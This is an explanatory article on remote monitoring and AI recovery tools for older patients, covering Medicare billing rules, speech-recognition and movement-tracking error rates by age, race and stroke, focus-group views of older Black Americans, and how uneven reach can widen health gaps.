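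Some patients may pay less from April 2027, when, according to CMS, approved accountable care organisations will be able to reduce or remove Part B charges for many items and services. These organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care and can keep part of any savings. There were 476 of them in the main Medicare programme in 2024. They can choose whether to lower charges, and can do so only for patients assigned to them, so a low income alone will not qualify anyone.

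Medicare has separate rules for telehealth visits, in which a clinician talks to the patient directly. Since January 2025 it has accepted audio-only calls to patients at home if the clinician can use video but the patient is unable or unwilling to. This helps patients like the Miami veterans who could not get their cameras to work. Congress has also extended payment for remote medical visits by rural health clinics and federally qualified health centres, which serve areas short of doctors, but only to the end of 2027. Clinics have to consider that date when deciding whether to buy equipment and train staff.

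Private insurers set their own policies, which can be narrower than Medicare's. *RPM Reimbursement* (Wicklund, 2025) contrasted Medicare's wider coverage for 2026 with a large insurer's plan to pay for remote monitoring in only two situations. HealthLeaders identified the insurer as UnitedHealthcare and reported that the news made some health-care leaders reconsider starting new programmes. A hospital whose patients have many different insurance plans may find it simpler to offer no monitoring than to work out who is covered.

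### Setting up the equipment

A patient who accepts the offer and has coverage still needs someone to show her how the tool works. In *Primary Care Practice Factors Associated With Telehealth Adoption in the United States*, Mackwood, Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that practices that provided this help used telehealth more. They analysed a 2022–2023 national survey of 1,071 primary care practices, which they divided into four groups by the share of visits held by video or telephone.

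| What the practice did or had | Lowest telehealth use (up to 10% of visits) | Highest telehealth use (over 35% of visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Helped or trained patients to use telehealth | 53% | 85% |
| Helped patients get better broadband access | 20% | 43% |
| Video system built into its electronic records | 70% | 70% |
| Rural location | 12% | 4% |

The practices that helped patients also held a smaller share of their remote visits by telephone alone, even after the researchers adjusted for practice size, ownership, location and finances. More of their patients apparently managed to use video. Connecting the video system to the electronic records, which makes work easier for staff, seemed to make no difference to the share of telephone-only visits.

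The survey does not prove that training increased telehealth use. A practice that already holds a third of its visits remotely has more reason to train its patients than one that rarely does. The telehealth figures are also practice leaders' own estimates, and only 36% of those invited took part. Still, the finding is consistent with what happened in Chongqing, where residents had the equipment but many could not operate it after a short lesson.

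Training takes staff time, and 74% of all practices in the survey said staff shortages had affected them. If training depends on staff having spare time, patients at the practices with the worst shortages are the most likely to miss out. Rural practices used telehealth less than others after the same adjustments, although their patients often have the furthest to travel.

### How missing readings become unpaid care

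A poor connection can cost the practice its payment even when the device works. Before 2026, Medicare paid a practice for supplying a monitoring device only if the device collected data on at least 16 days in a 30-day period, according to *Top 5 Rules for Medicare 2024 Remote Patient Monitoring*, a guide from the law firm Foley.

Consider a patient whose monitor takes five days to start working after she gets home. It works for a week, and then her mobile plan runs out of data for ten days. The monitor collects readings again for the rest of the month:

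days with readings = 30 − 5 − 10 = 15

Under the old rule, a practice was paid for supplying a device only if the patient recorded at least 16 days of results. If she recorded 15, the practice was paid nothing for supplying it, even though it had bought the device, taught her to use it and read the results.

Irregular faults could have the same effect. If readings got through on half of all days at random, a patient would reach 16 days in only about 43% of months. At 60% of days, she would reach it in about 82% of months, and at 90%, in almost every month. A slightly worse connection could therefore greatly reduce how often the practice was paid.

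Medicare's billing rule for remote physiologic monitoring changed in January 2026. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, lists a new billing code for 2 to 15 days of data in its guide *Remote Physiologic Monitoring (RPM)*. Medical Economics (2025) reports a similar change for therapeutic monitoring.

| Days with data in a 30-day period | Device payment before 2026 | Device payment in 2026 |
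|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No | No |
| 2 to 15 | No | Yes, under the new code |
| 16 to 30 | Yes | Yes |

Practices can now bill for monitoring patients who have 15 days of readings or who need monitoring for only a week after leaving hospital, neither of which the old rule allowed. A practice can still lose the payment if the device never connects, which is most likely for patients with the worst internet service and nobody to help them.

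Equipment can reduce the risk further. A monitor with its own mobile connection does not depend on the patient's data plan. One that stores readings and uploads them later should preserve the days affected by a short outage, if it records when the patient took each reading. Neither feature would help if the patient had stopped using the device.

The old threshold probably affected who received monitoring as well as who was paid for it. After a few unpaid months, a practice would have had good reason to choose patients with reliable broadband. This could exclude poorer people even if no manager intended to discriminate against them. The 2026 change makes such selection less profitable, but practices may continue it for some time.

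### Who reads the results

Medicare pays separately for the time clinicians and their staff spend reviewing the data and managing treatment. These payments do not depend on a minimum number of days of readings. Until 2026, a practice had to spend at least 20 minutes in a month before it could bill. UTHealth Houston's billing guide, *Remote Patient Monitoring (RPM)*, lists the current codes, one for 10 to 19 minutes and another for 20 minutes or more. Both require at least one real-time exchange with the patient during the month. If the patient is hard of hearing, shares a phone or does not answer calls from unknown numbers, staff may spend time on the readings and still be unable to bill for it.

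Small practices often lack the staff for remote monitoring. If a rural doctor has 30 monitored patients and each needs 20 minutes a month, the work totals ten hours a month, far too little to justify hiring a full-time nurse. A company that contracts with 16 such practices would have 160 hours of work, about enough for one full-time nurse. Outside companies can therefore provide monitoring where a practice could not afford to do it alone.

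*Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices* (Zionts, 2026) describes Dianne Williams, a patient in rural Georgia who takes her blood pressure at home with a cuff that transmits the results to her doctor and a remote nurse. The nurse telephones her every month, and Williams sees the doctor every three months. She said the programme had helped her lose weight and lower her blood pressure.

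In July 2026, CMS proposed to stop paying for monitoring by outside contractors from January 2027 and to cover only monitoring by clinical staff employed by the practice. The government's inspector general had raised concerns about fraud, missing data, and patients who received no treatment from the clinician who had prescribed the device. The last of these is a serious failure for a patient in recovery, because monitoring doesn't protect her if a company collects her readings and bills for them but her own doctor never looks at them.

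Caroline Pearson, who heads the non-profit Peterson Center on Healthcare, told Zionts that the rule would greatly reduce remote monitoring for many Medicare patients and that rural communities would be among the worst affected. The National Community Pharmacists Association, whose members provide some of these services, made a similar argument about rural patients. Both the association and the monitoring companies have a financial interest in the outcome.

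CMS kept its rule ending payment for contractors' remote monitoring work but postponed it to January 1, 2029 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). The rule covers both physiological and therapeutic monitoring, according to the pharmacists' association NCPA (2026). As of December 2026, a practice can still use an outside company, but a hospital planning a five-year programme cannot count on doing so for the full five years.

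CMS could address both the inspector general's complaint and Pearson's by paying for contractors only if the patient's own clinician receives the results and acts on them. This rule would be harder to enforce than a ban, because an auditor can check who employs a nurse more easily than whether a doctor read the nurse's message. But who employs the nurse matters less to patients than whether anyone can change their treatment.

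### Home health agencies

After a hospital stay, many older Americans receive visits from a home health agency, which sends nurses and therapists to people who have difficulty leaving the house. These agencies seem well placed to introduce recovery tools, because their staff already visit the patient's home and can see whether it has a signal, a suitable device and a safe place to exercise.

In a national survey of 474 Medicare-certified agencies between November 2022 and March 2024, 69% used telehealth in some form, though much of this was ordinary communication. The most common use, reported by 60% of agencies, was connecting patients with their doctors or specialists, often by telephone. While 39% monitored patients remotely, only 14% did so with dedicated devices such as wearable sensors or vital-sign monitors.

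Rural agencies relied more on the telephone for remote visits, and urban agencies on video.

| How agencies used telehealth | Urban agencies | Rural agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Video for remote visits | 27% | 17% |
| Audio only for remote visits | 15% | 25% |
| Video when care begins | 13% | 3% |
| Video for monitoring | 9% | 4% |

Likely reasons include poorer broadband and fewer suitable devices in rural areas, although the survey did not test these explanations. About a third of the invited agencies took part, and the results may overstate telehealth use if agencies interested in it were more willing to respond.

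A telephone call is much better than no contact. A nurse can ask about pain or a fever, and the patient needs no new skill to answer. But a therapist cannot tell over the phone whether a patient is bending her knee far enough or leaning to one side as she walks. Rural patients are therefore less likely to get remote care that could replace a long journey to a physiotherapist.

Medicare's payment rules discourage home health agencies from providing more remote care. Medicare does not pay them separately for remote visits, and a video call cannot replace a visit that the patient's care plan requires in person. An agency that buys monitors has to pay for them out of its existing fees. It might save money if the monitors prevent unnecessary trips between scheduled visits, but a small agency is less likely to recover the cost because it has fewer patients.

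Home health agencies have had to report telehealth on their Medicare claims since July 2023, so better information about who gets these services should be available. The codes distinguish video, audio-only calls and remote monitoring, and record how many days the monitoring lasted. Researchers could match the claims to patients' age, race, income and address to find out who receives only telephone calls.

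### When there is nobody to respond

Supporters often argue that recovery tools are most valuable where clinicians are scarce. Landi (2026), in *States are betting millions on remote monitoring*, reports that American states are investing heavily in remote monitoring and virtual care to fill gaps in rural services. Some evidence suggests that people in such places will use the technology. *Ethics and Equity Challenges in Telerehabilitation for Older Adults* notes that people in some South Korean cities with few medical facilities used digital health services more than people in more urbanised areas, although rural residents generally use them less.

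The argument is strongest for exercise coaching, which a patient can start while waiting for a therapist or use where the only alternative is general advice. The stroke clinicians in England also saw a benefit for overstretched services, and 36 of the 49 said telerehabilitation allowed them to provide more intensive therapy. One assistant pointed out that calling a patient who lives an hour away, instead of visiting, saves two hours of driving.

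Monitoring is different, because a reading does nothing for the patient until someone acts on it. The number of people it helps depends on three quantities:

patients helped in time = complications × share detected × share answered in time

Suppose 10 of 100 patients develop a complication after surgery and the monitoring system detects eight of them. If staff respond in time to only 25% of the alerts, two patients get help. Software that detected all ten complications would raise that to two or three, while enough staff to respond in time to 90% of the original alerts would raise it to about seven. A health service with few nurses may therefore gain more from hiring another nurse than from buying a more accurate algorithm.

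This calculation leaves out false alarms, which take up the same nurses' time, and patients who would have called for help anyway. Some of those patients might wait longer if they believe someone is watching their readings, in which case unattended monitoring could be worse than none.

How quickly someone has to respond depends on the patient's condition. A monthly call may be enough for a patient like Williams, who is trying to lower her blood pressure over many months, but it is far too slow for a woman whose calf swells a week after a knee replacement. She may need a scan that day, and an alert won't get her one if the nearest hospital is two hours away and she has no transport. The requirements CMS lists for remote monitoring under Medicare specify days of data and minutes of staff time, but set no deadline for responding to an alarming reading. The English rules for virtual wards, by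 contrast, require cover day and night.

Even exercise coaching needs some clinical support, given the possible increase in falls in the VERITAS trial. Frail patients who start a programme without an assessment may be at greater risk. A therapist who is available only occasionally may be most useful assessing patients at the start, adjusting the programme when they improve or stop progressing, and seeing those in difficulty.

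A physiotherapist in one of the English stroke teams joined home visits by video from the office when a rehabilitation assistant needed advice on a patient's exercises. The assistant could bring the device, hold the camera and steady the patient, so the patient needed no equipment or technical skill of their own. This still required a connection and a staff member in the home, but it let one physiotherapist help patients in several places without hours of driving.

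## Whether the AI suits the patients who receive it

Even with a good connection, a suitable device and a clinician who reads the results, a patient may benefit less than others from an AI recovery tool. The software may transcribe her speech incorrectly, misjudge the position of her joints or give advice she cannot follow. These failures are harder to spot than a dead battery because the tool keeps running without showing an error message.

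### Speech recognition and age

A voice assistant has to turn speech into text before it can do anything else. Researchers count its mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) ÷ words spoken

If a patient says "my calf is hot and swollen" and the software writes "my cough is hot and swollen", one word in six is wrong, an error rate of 17%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words. It also counts every mistake equally, although writing "cough" for "calf" could hide a sign of a blood clot and writing "the calf" for "my calf" would do no harm.

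Age alone does not seem to make recent software unusable. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight speech recognition models on recordings of ten Dutch people aged 65 or over discussing quality of life and frailty with a health chatbot. The best model, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, had an error rate of 6%, ignoring punctuation and fillers such as "um". Its error rate was 3% on recordings of older Dutch people reading aloud. A version of Whisper with extra training on older Dutch speakers did worse on the conversations, at 14%.

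The test used only 11 minutes of speech and had no younger speakers for comparison. The researchers also made their reference transcripts by correcting Whisper large-v3's output, which may have made that model look more accurate than it was. But *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports similar rates of 9% to 10% for three versions of Whisper on older people's spontaneous speech. Many of the words missing from those transcripts were hesitations, which a clinician usually doesn't need.

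The average does not show how alarming some of the mistakes were. When one of the Dutch participants said "it's okay", an earlier version of Whisper wrote a sentence thanking viewers for watching, probably because it was trained on video captions. Another version turned "too complicated again" into a statement that things were very good. Both answers were short, which gives the software little context, and short answers are common in follow-up calls about symptoms. Telling only "yes" from "no" is easier, but an assistant would still need to check answers that make no sense.

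Speech recognition can also fail when patients speak quietly. *WhisperD* (2025) found that Whisper sometimes produced no text when a person with dementia spoke softly, and invented text when it could not recognize the words. If a service records a missing answer as "no symptoms", it could miss a patient who is too weak to speak loudly.

### Accent and dialect

Differences by race and accent are larger and better documented. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers.

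Both rates may sound low, but errors add up over a sentence. If each word is equally likely to be wrong, then:

share of ten-word answers without a mistake = (1 − word error rate)¹⁰

This gives 75% for White speakers and 41% for Black speakers. Both shares are probably higher in practice because errors tend to cluster, but a Black patient would still have to repeat or correct herself more often.

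The model with the smallest gap in error rates between groups is not necessarily the best choice for the group that fares worst. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. But a hospital that chose it for its small gap would get more errors for both groups than with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The hospital would need to compare each group's error rate as well as the gap.

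Accents can cause errors even in large speech recognition models. On Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0%, slightly worse than the 17.6% of a version about a sixth of its size. Half of the larger model's errors were words that nobody had said. Background noise can also widen the gap between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but did not rise for Canadian ones. Household noise, such as a television in the next room, may therefore cause more errors for patients with some accents than for others.

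In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognition systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. Software has become much more accurate since then, but the gaps have not reliably closed. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The average gap between a standard accent and the worst-recognised one ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it clearly narrowed over time in only two of the eight sets. The typical gap is smaller, because these figures are for the worst-recognised accent.

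Grammar explains some of the errors. African American English allows speakers to leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers and found that speech recognition software made more errors when speakers did this. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the missing word did not consistently shrink. The software may therefore incorrectly transcribe a patient who says "my knee swollen", even though the sentence is grammatical in her dialect.

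None of these comparisons gives an error rate for older Black patients. Ginjala and colleagues analysed age and ethnicity separately, and the age group with the most errors varied by model.

### Slurred speech and aphasia after a stroke

A stroke can slur speech by weakening the muscles that produce it (dysarthria), or damage the ability to find and understand words (aphasia). Sanguedolce, Price and colleagues (2026) say in *SONIVA database* that up to 40% of stroke survivors have trouble communicating, double the figure that Stockley and colleagues give.

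Three recent tests show how much speech recognition results depend on the speaker and the task. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 systems on a much larger collection. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (Davudova, Gruia and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 87 stroke patients and 132 people without a stroke naming pictures. Both groups were about 62 years old on average.

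| Speakers | Software | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with mildly slurred speech | Leading commercial services | About 1–2% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Four people with severely slurred speech | All eight commercial services | Over 51% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| People with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome | Best system without extra training | 13% | Moure and colleagues |
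| The same group | Voxtral, after training on similar speech | 7% | Moure and colleagues |
| Stroke patients naming pictures | Whisper (medium) as released | 98% | Davudova and colleagues |
| People without a stroke naming pictures | Whisper (medium) as released | 91% | Davudova and colleagues |
| Stroke patients naming pictures | Best version after extra training | 26% | Davudova and colleagues |
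| People without a stroke naming pictures | Best version after extra training | 9% | Davudova and colleagues |

Before extra training, Whisper failed at picture naming even for people without a stroke, so most of its trouble was with single words. Its 98% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle conversation. Even after extra training, its error rate was about three times as high for stroke patients as for people of the same age without a stroke.

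Training can also hide speech errors that a therapist needs to hear. When a patient said "comg" for "comb", the trained software wrote "comb". That helps if she is asking for her comb, but in a speech exercise it would credit her with a word she had not managed to say. The training also did not transfer well to single words from people with cerebral palsy or ALS, on which every version that Davudova and colleagues trained had an error rate above 73%.

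Hospitals usually know a patient's diagnosis and could give it to the software, but this may not help. When Moure and colleagues gave ten models the diagnosis and clinicians' descriptions of the person's speech, some models changed little and others got worse.

Stroke patients are also scarce in the recordings that developers use. *CANDOR* (2026) combines existing collections of slurred speech and includes 2,055 affected speakers. Of these, 111 had had a stroke, and 97 of those came from a single collection. The subset that Moure and colleagues tested included no stroke patients. Sanguedolce and colleagues are filling part of this gap with annotated recordings of 571 British stroke survivors, but the survivors' average age is only about 61.

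In *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, Mills, Duffy and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions and found that they often change how they speak when voice software recognizes their speech poorly. Speaking more clearly may be good practice for some patients, but the effort may lead someone exhausted after a stroke to stop using the tool.

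### Movement tracking in an ordinary home

A camera-based exercise app has to locate joints that the camera may not show clearly. Loose trousers can hide the knee, and a walking frame can hide a shin or an ankle. Poor light reduces the detail in the picture. In a cluttered room, the patient may be unable to stand far enough back, or an armchair may block the camera's view of her feet. If a relative stands beside her in case she falls, the software may mark the relative's leg instead of hers.

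A small mistake in locating a joint can produce a large error in the angle. Suppose a patient's leg is straight, with 40 centimetres from hip to knee and the same from knee to ankle. If the software places her knee 5 centimetres too far forward, then:

apparent bend = 2 × arctan(5 ÷ 40) = 14°

The app would show 14° of bend in a straight leg, more than twice the average gain of 6.4° that Zhang, Mei and colleagues found for patients using an app after a knee replacement. The app might prompt the patient to straighten a leg that is already straight, which could be painful.

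Her progress would still be right if the error stayed the same:

measured change = true change + (error now − error before)

If a patient's knee angle is misread by the same 14° in both weeks, the error cancels out when the weeks are compared. But if she wears baggy trousers one week and shorts the next, her knee may seem to have changed by 14°. A therapist who sees only the dashboard could wrongly conclude that the exercises are working or that she has had a setback.

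It is hard to say how often this happens to older patients, because separate results for different patient groups are seldom available. Abdalla and colleagues found that video-based programs lose accuracy outside the laboratory, so developers' own figures are a poor guide to how an app will perform for an 80-year-old with a walking frame in a dim living room.

Abdalla and colleagues want developers to state how much less accurate a tool is in real-world use than in the laboratory before a health service adopts it. A hospital could also run its own check by having a physiotherapist measure the knee angles of 30 patients by hand while the app measures them. The sample would include some patients who use walking frames and some in their usual clothes, so that the hospital could compare the app's errors in each group. Thirty patients would be too few to detect a modest difference between groups,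 but enough to reveal an error of 14° if it were common.

### Advice that does not fit the patient

A large language model that writes recovery advice can repeat false beliefs from its training text. *Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants* (Green, Polite and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Omiye and colleagues in which some models repeated the myth that Black people feel less pain than White people. A recovering patient given such advice might put up with pain that needs treatment. The models in that study are now several generations old, so it doesn't show how often current models make this kind of error, but tests should still check for it.

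Avoiding any mention of race might not solve the problem. One participant in Green's study wanted advice specific to Black people and said that cholesterol considered high in White people was a normal baseline for Black people. Green and colleagues point to evidence that the risks associated with cholesterol differ between the two groups, but a difference in risk does not make a high reading normal. An assistant that agreed with the participant could leave a risk untreated.

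Other errors come from assumptions about money and help at home. In one of the team's scenarios, an assistant uses the food in a patient's kitchen to create a recipe that includes all the main food groups, which is possible only if she can afford to keep that food in the house. In another, the assistant asks the user to fetch a yoga mat, which assumes the user owns one. Advice to do a balance exercise with someone standing by is useless to a patient who lives alone. A doctor who checked this advice without knowing the patient's circumstances would find no medical error in it.

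Patients often leave out the details that would prevent such mistakes. In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) collected 57 requests for technical help from 27 people aged 60 or over and judged 24 of them incomplete. When a language model clarified and rephrased the requests, the share of correct automated answers rose from 35% to 69%. The requests were about phones and apps, not health, and the study had no younger comparison group, so the problem may not be specific to older people. But a patient who asks only "what should I eat?" is also likely to get an answer that ignores her budget.

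To measure these errors by group, researchers could ask an assistant the same medical question many times, changing the patient's race, income or living arrangements. Clinicians who did not know which model wrote each answer would then judge whether the advice was correct and whether that patient could follow it, since medically correct advice might still include a recipe the patient can't afford.

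An assistant can give more suitable advice if patients tell it about their income, food and who is at home, but some patients have good reason to keep this information private.

### What older Black Americans thought of a voice-assisted programme

Green and colleagues asked 26 Black adults in the United States about a planned recovery programme for older people who have had a serious illness, such as cancer. Over 12 weeks, a voice assistant with a screen would guide patients through exercise, nutrition, fall prevention and emotional wellbeing. The participants were 59 or older, with an average age of about 70, and 17 said they had been through recovery themselves or had cared for someone who had.

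The team held five focus groups by video call. The people in each group knew one another, for example through a sewing group or a college fraternity. The participants watched three short videos. In the first, the assistant led breathing exercises while reading from *Pride and Prejudice*. In the second, each completed exercise added a flower to a digital garden. In the third, the user taught the assistant the exercises her physiotherapist had given her.

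Fifteen participants also had individual sessions of about half an hour, in which a researcher showed them twelve storyboards. These were simple drawings of an assistant called Carol helping an older woman called Nana. They covered more sensitive subjects, such as weight and mental health, which people might not want to discuss in front of friends. Nobody used a working assistant, so the study shows how people expected to feel about one, not whether they would keep using it.

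All the participants wanted a programme that adapted to a person's abilities. They liked a storyboard in which Nana's back hurts and Carol offers exercises she can do in bed. Several wanted reminders, and most wanted a proper introduction. One woman, whose knee was replaced just as the COVID-19 pandemic closed her physiotherapy clinic, said the programme would have been very helpful when she had to exercise at home.

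Most also wanted the programme to reflect Black culture. One man pointed out that none of the books on offer were by or about Black people. A woman did not want to hear "a white person in my house all day" giving her instructions. But they disagreed about what to change. One man suggested the comedian Redd Foxx to demonstrate the exercises, and another thought that went too far. Many participants also criticised the Spanish accent of the Latina actress in the videos, so a voice that makes some patients feel included may put others off.

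Their fears were mostly about control and responsibility. Everyone wanted Carol to ask permission before starting an activity, and many disliked the idea of her "noticing" things about Nana without being asked. Some worried about where their data would go or whether a company might sell it. One man asked what liability Carol would have if he followed her advice and injured himself. A woman imagined getting hurt with nobody else in the house.

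Green and colleagues relate these worries to a history of abuse in American medicine. In the Tuskegee study, for example, researchers deliberately withheld penicillin from more than 300 Black men with syphilis.

Stigma was another obstacle. Many participants thought the programme was a good idea for frailer people but not for themselves. One woman who had recovered from knee surgery said she would probably never be in Nana's position because she moved all the time. Another said she would accept a camera if she needed as much support as Nana did.

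In response, the team redesigned the planned programme:

- A clinician chooses a version for patients who can walk, who use a chair or who are confined to bed, and can then adjust it.
- The patient's screen no longer includes the books, the garden or other material with strong cultural associations.
- A chat feature lets the clinician or an AI chatbot send messages and explain why each activity matters.
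- In a further sketch, the assistant asks every couple of weeks whether the patient still wants reminders.

The first change closely matches what participants asked for. The second removes material that put some of them off, but a neutral screen does not reflect Black culture. The team's answer on accountability is weaker still. They recommend explaining clearly who is liable and that patients cannot hold the assistant itself responsible. This is honest but would not help the woman who gets hurt alone at home. A health service could go further by naming a clinician responsible for the programme, as NHS England requires for virtual wards.

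Participants also warned that the programme might cost too much and that poor internet service keeps many Black people from using technology. Both barriers are plausible, but the study did not measure them. Of the 26 participants, 25 had Wi-Fi at home, 17 had household incomes above $75,000, and at least 14 had a postgraduate degree. The team acknowledges that its findings may not apply to people with less money or education. Poorer patients might worry more about cost, or they might accept a less private tool because they have no other help.

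### Is reluctance something to correct?

Sharifi and colleagues describe older people as "active, discriminating users" who weigh a technology's risks against their own values. They reject the view, often held in health services, that reluctance is a lack of knowledge or confidence that training can fix. Much of what Green's participants said fits Sharifi's description. Their fear that a voice assistant would not suit them is consistent with the higher error rates for Black speakers, and their fear of injury is consistent with the possible increase in falls in the VERITAS trial.

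Many participants also said they would accept more intrusion if they were in greater need. That is a sensible way to weigh risks against benefits, since a patient with nobody to help her gains much more from Carol than one who has a therapist and a husband at home. The second patient gives up some privacy for little benefit.

Some reluctance, though, comes from mistaken beliefs. People who believe that fall prevention is only for the frail may turn down exercises that would help them avoid becoming frail. The woman who had already had knee surgery was probably too confident that she would never need such help again. Clear information about her own risk might change her mind, as might a programme that did not present its user as helpless.

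A useful test is whether a patient would still refuse if she had accurate information. An explanation should be enough if she thinks the camera records all day when it actually runs only during exercises. But if she refuses because the software often misunderstands people who speak as she does, persuading her to use it would not make it safer. The developer needs to fix the software, and until then the service should offer her another form of care.

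Services often lack the facts this test requires. A nurse cannot tell stroke patients how often an assistant will misunderstand them if nobody has tried it with people whose speech is similar. The nurse also cannot reassure patients about privacy if the hospital does not know what the supplier does with the recordings. Until the service can answer these questions, a patient who declines the tool may be judging the risk better than the people who offer it.

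## How the barriers combine and whether AI widens the gap

A health service may tolerate losing a third of its patients at one step, but those who remain still face the next one. A patient with a good internet connection also has to be offered the tool, be able to use it, and keep using it. A tool's reach is the share of patients who use it among those who could benefit. If reach is much lower among older people on low incomes, the tool can widen the gap in health even when it works equally well for everyone who uses it.

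### How the losses multiply

The average benefit across a whole group, including people who never use the tool, is:

average benefit = share connected × share able to use the tool × share offered it × share who continue × effect among users

Each share is a proportion of the people who passed the previous step, so "share able" means the share of connected patients who can operate the tool. The product of the first four terms is the tool's reach.

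The numbers below are invented. Group A is better off, and Group B consists of older people on low incomes.

| Step | Group A: share who pass | Group A: left of 1,000 | Group B: share who pass | Group B: left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 90% | 900 | 68% | 680 |
| Able to use the tool | 80% | 720 | 50% | 340 |
| Offered it | 50% | 360 | 30% | 102 |
| Continue | 70% | 252 | 70% | 71 |

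The tool reaches 25% of Group A and 7% of Group B. Group B's share is at least 60% of Group A's at every step, but its final reach is only 28% of Group A's. If every user gains 10 points on a recovery scale, the average rises by 2.5 points in Group A and 0.7 in Group B. The gap between the groups grows by about 1.8 points, although nobody is worse off.

If Group B were as well connected as Group A, its reach would rise only to about 9%. Training that made Group B as able as Group A would raise it to 11%, and offering the tool as often would raise it to 12%. Because the shares multiply, the gain depends on the proportional increase, so raising a share from 30% to 50% helps more than raising one from 68% to 90%. Group B's reach would rise to 25% only if the service did all three.

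Even 9% may be too high, because it assumes that newly connected people are as able to use the tool as people already online. In practice, the same people tend to face several barriers. *Digital interventions in medication adherence* cites a British survey of 2,009 women with breast cancer in which 20% had no access to a tablet or smartphone. These women were more likely to be older, have less education and live in a deprived area. If only a quarter of the newly connected people in Group B could use the tool, its reach would rise to about 8%.

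The formula is close to a model by Veinot and colleagues, in which a digital health tool can create inequality through access, uptake, adherence or effectiveness. *Equity and Accessibility of Washington State’s COVID-19 Digital Exposure Notification Tool* applies the model to a phone system that warned people of possible infection. The paper focuses on access and uptake because a tool can do little for a community that doesn't adopt it.

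### The case for widening and the case for narrowing

The gap can widen even if nobody intends to be unfair. In the invented example, it grows even though the effect is the same in both groups. In practice, the effect may be smaller in the poorer group. Mercer, Al‐Masri and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Mechanisms Influencing Socioeconomic Disparities in Outcomes*, warn that digital programmes for diet, exercise and weight may work less well for disadvantaged people, so wider access alone might not prevent inequality from growing.

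Early users can also influence how an app develops and whether hospitals buy more of it. If most of them are well off, the company learns from their complaints and data, and the app improves for the people it already suits. The hospital sees good results from these users and buys more licences.

A tool can narrow the gap if patients in Group B would otherwise receive much less care than those in Group A, because its effect is the improvement over the care a patient would have had without it. Suppose patients in Group A would have seen a physiotherapist anyway, so the tool adds only 1 point, while patients in Group B would have gone home with a leaflet, so it adds 10. With the reach in the earlier example, the average gain is 0.25 points in Group A and 0.71 in Group B. The gap shrinks by almost half a point even though the tool reaches far more of Group A. If users in Group A gained 10 points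 each instead, users in Group B would have to gain more than 35 each before the gap began to close, which no exercise app is likely to achieve.

The back-pain trials make this a realistic possibility, since remote exercise beat general advice but not in-person exercise. *Tele-Rehabilitation and Tele-Diagnostics in Shoulder Disorders* reports that some low- and middle-income countries have fewer than one physiotherapist per 100,000 people. *Web-Based Interventions for Behavior Change and Self-Management* describes an older example from Australia, where online cognitive behavioural therapy made treatment available to rural patients who had trouble finding a trained therapist.

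Ordinary care is unequal too. Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors* that people of lower socioeconomic status lag behind in vaccination and in access to medicines for chronic disease. A digital tool could therefore reduce inequality even if it was not equally accessible to everyone, as long as it was less unequal than the care it added to or replaced. Poorer groups also do not always have lower uptake. *Inequalities in the uptake of, adherence to and effectiveness of behavioural weight management interventions* cites British medical records suggesting that people living in deprivation may be more likely to use weight-management services.

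Both arguments are sound, so whether AI widens the gap depends on the size of each term in the formula and on what other care is available. In many countries, AI could narrow the gap where there are no therapists and widen it where there are plenty.

### Uptake differs more clearly than results

In *Inequalities in Exclusively Mobile Interventions Targeting Weight‐Related Behaviors*, König, Forbes and colleagues (2025) reviewed 88 observational studies of phone apps and wearables for diet, exercise and weight. Observational studies record what people do instead of assigning them to a tool. Younger and better-off people were mostly more likely to take up the tools, but there was no similar pattern in how much people used them or how well they worked. This suggests that inequality arises mainly before people start using the tools.

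The participants had no known medical condition, so their results may not fully apply to patients recovering from surgery. Trials have also produced different results. König and colleagues cite a review by Western and colleagues in which digital programmes increased physical activity among people of high socioeconomic position but not among those of low position. However, Jiang and colleagues note that Ronteltap and colleagues found benefits for diet in low-income or otherwise disadvantaged groups. Both findings could be right because they concern different behaviours.

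Jiang and colleagues examined 41 reviews and found that researchers most often reported age, gender and place of residence. Income and education were among the characteristics researchers seldom reported, so results could differ between rich and poor in many studies without anyone having checked.

Selection may explain why observational studies and trials disagree. Poorer people who find an app, install it and keep it on an old phone have already overcome several obstacles, and they are probably more determined than most people in their position. In a trial, researchers recruit people and give them the tool, so trials may include more people who would never have found it themselves. If this is right, the effect among poorer users would fall as more of them used the tool.

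### Older people who stayed with a programme

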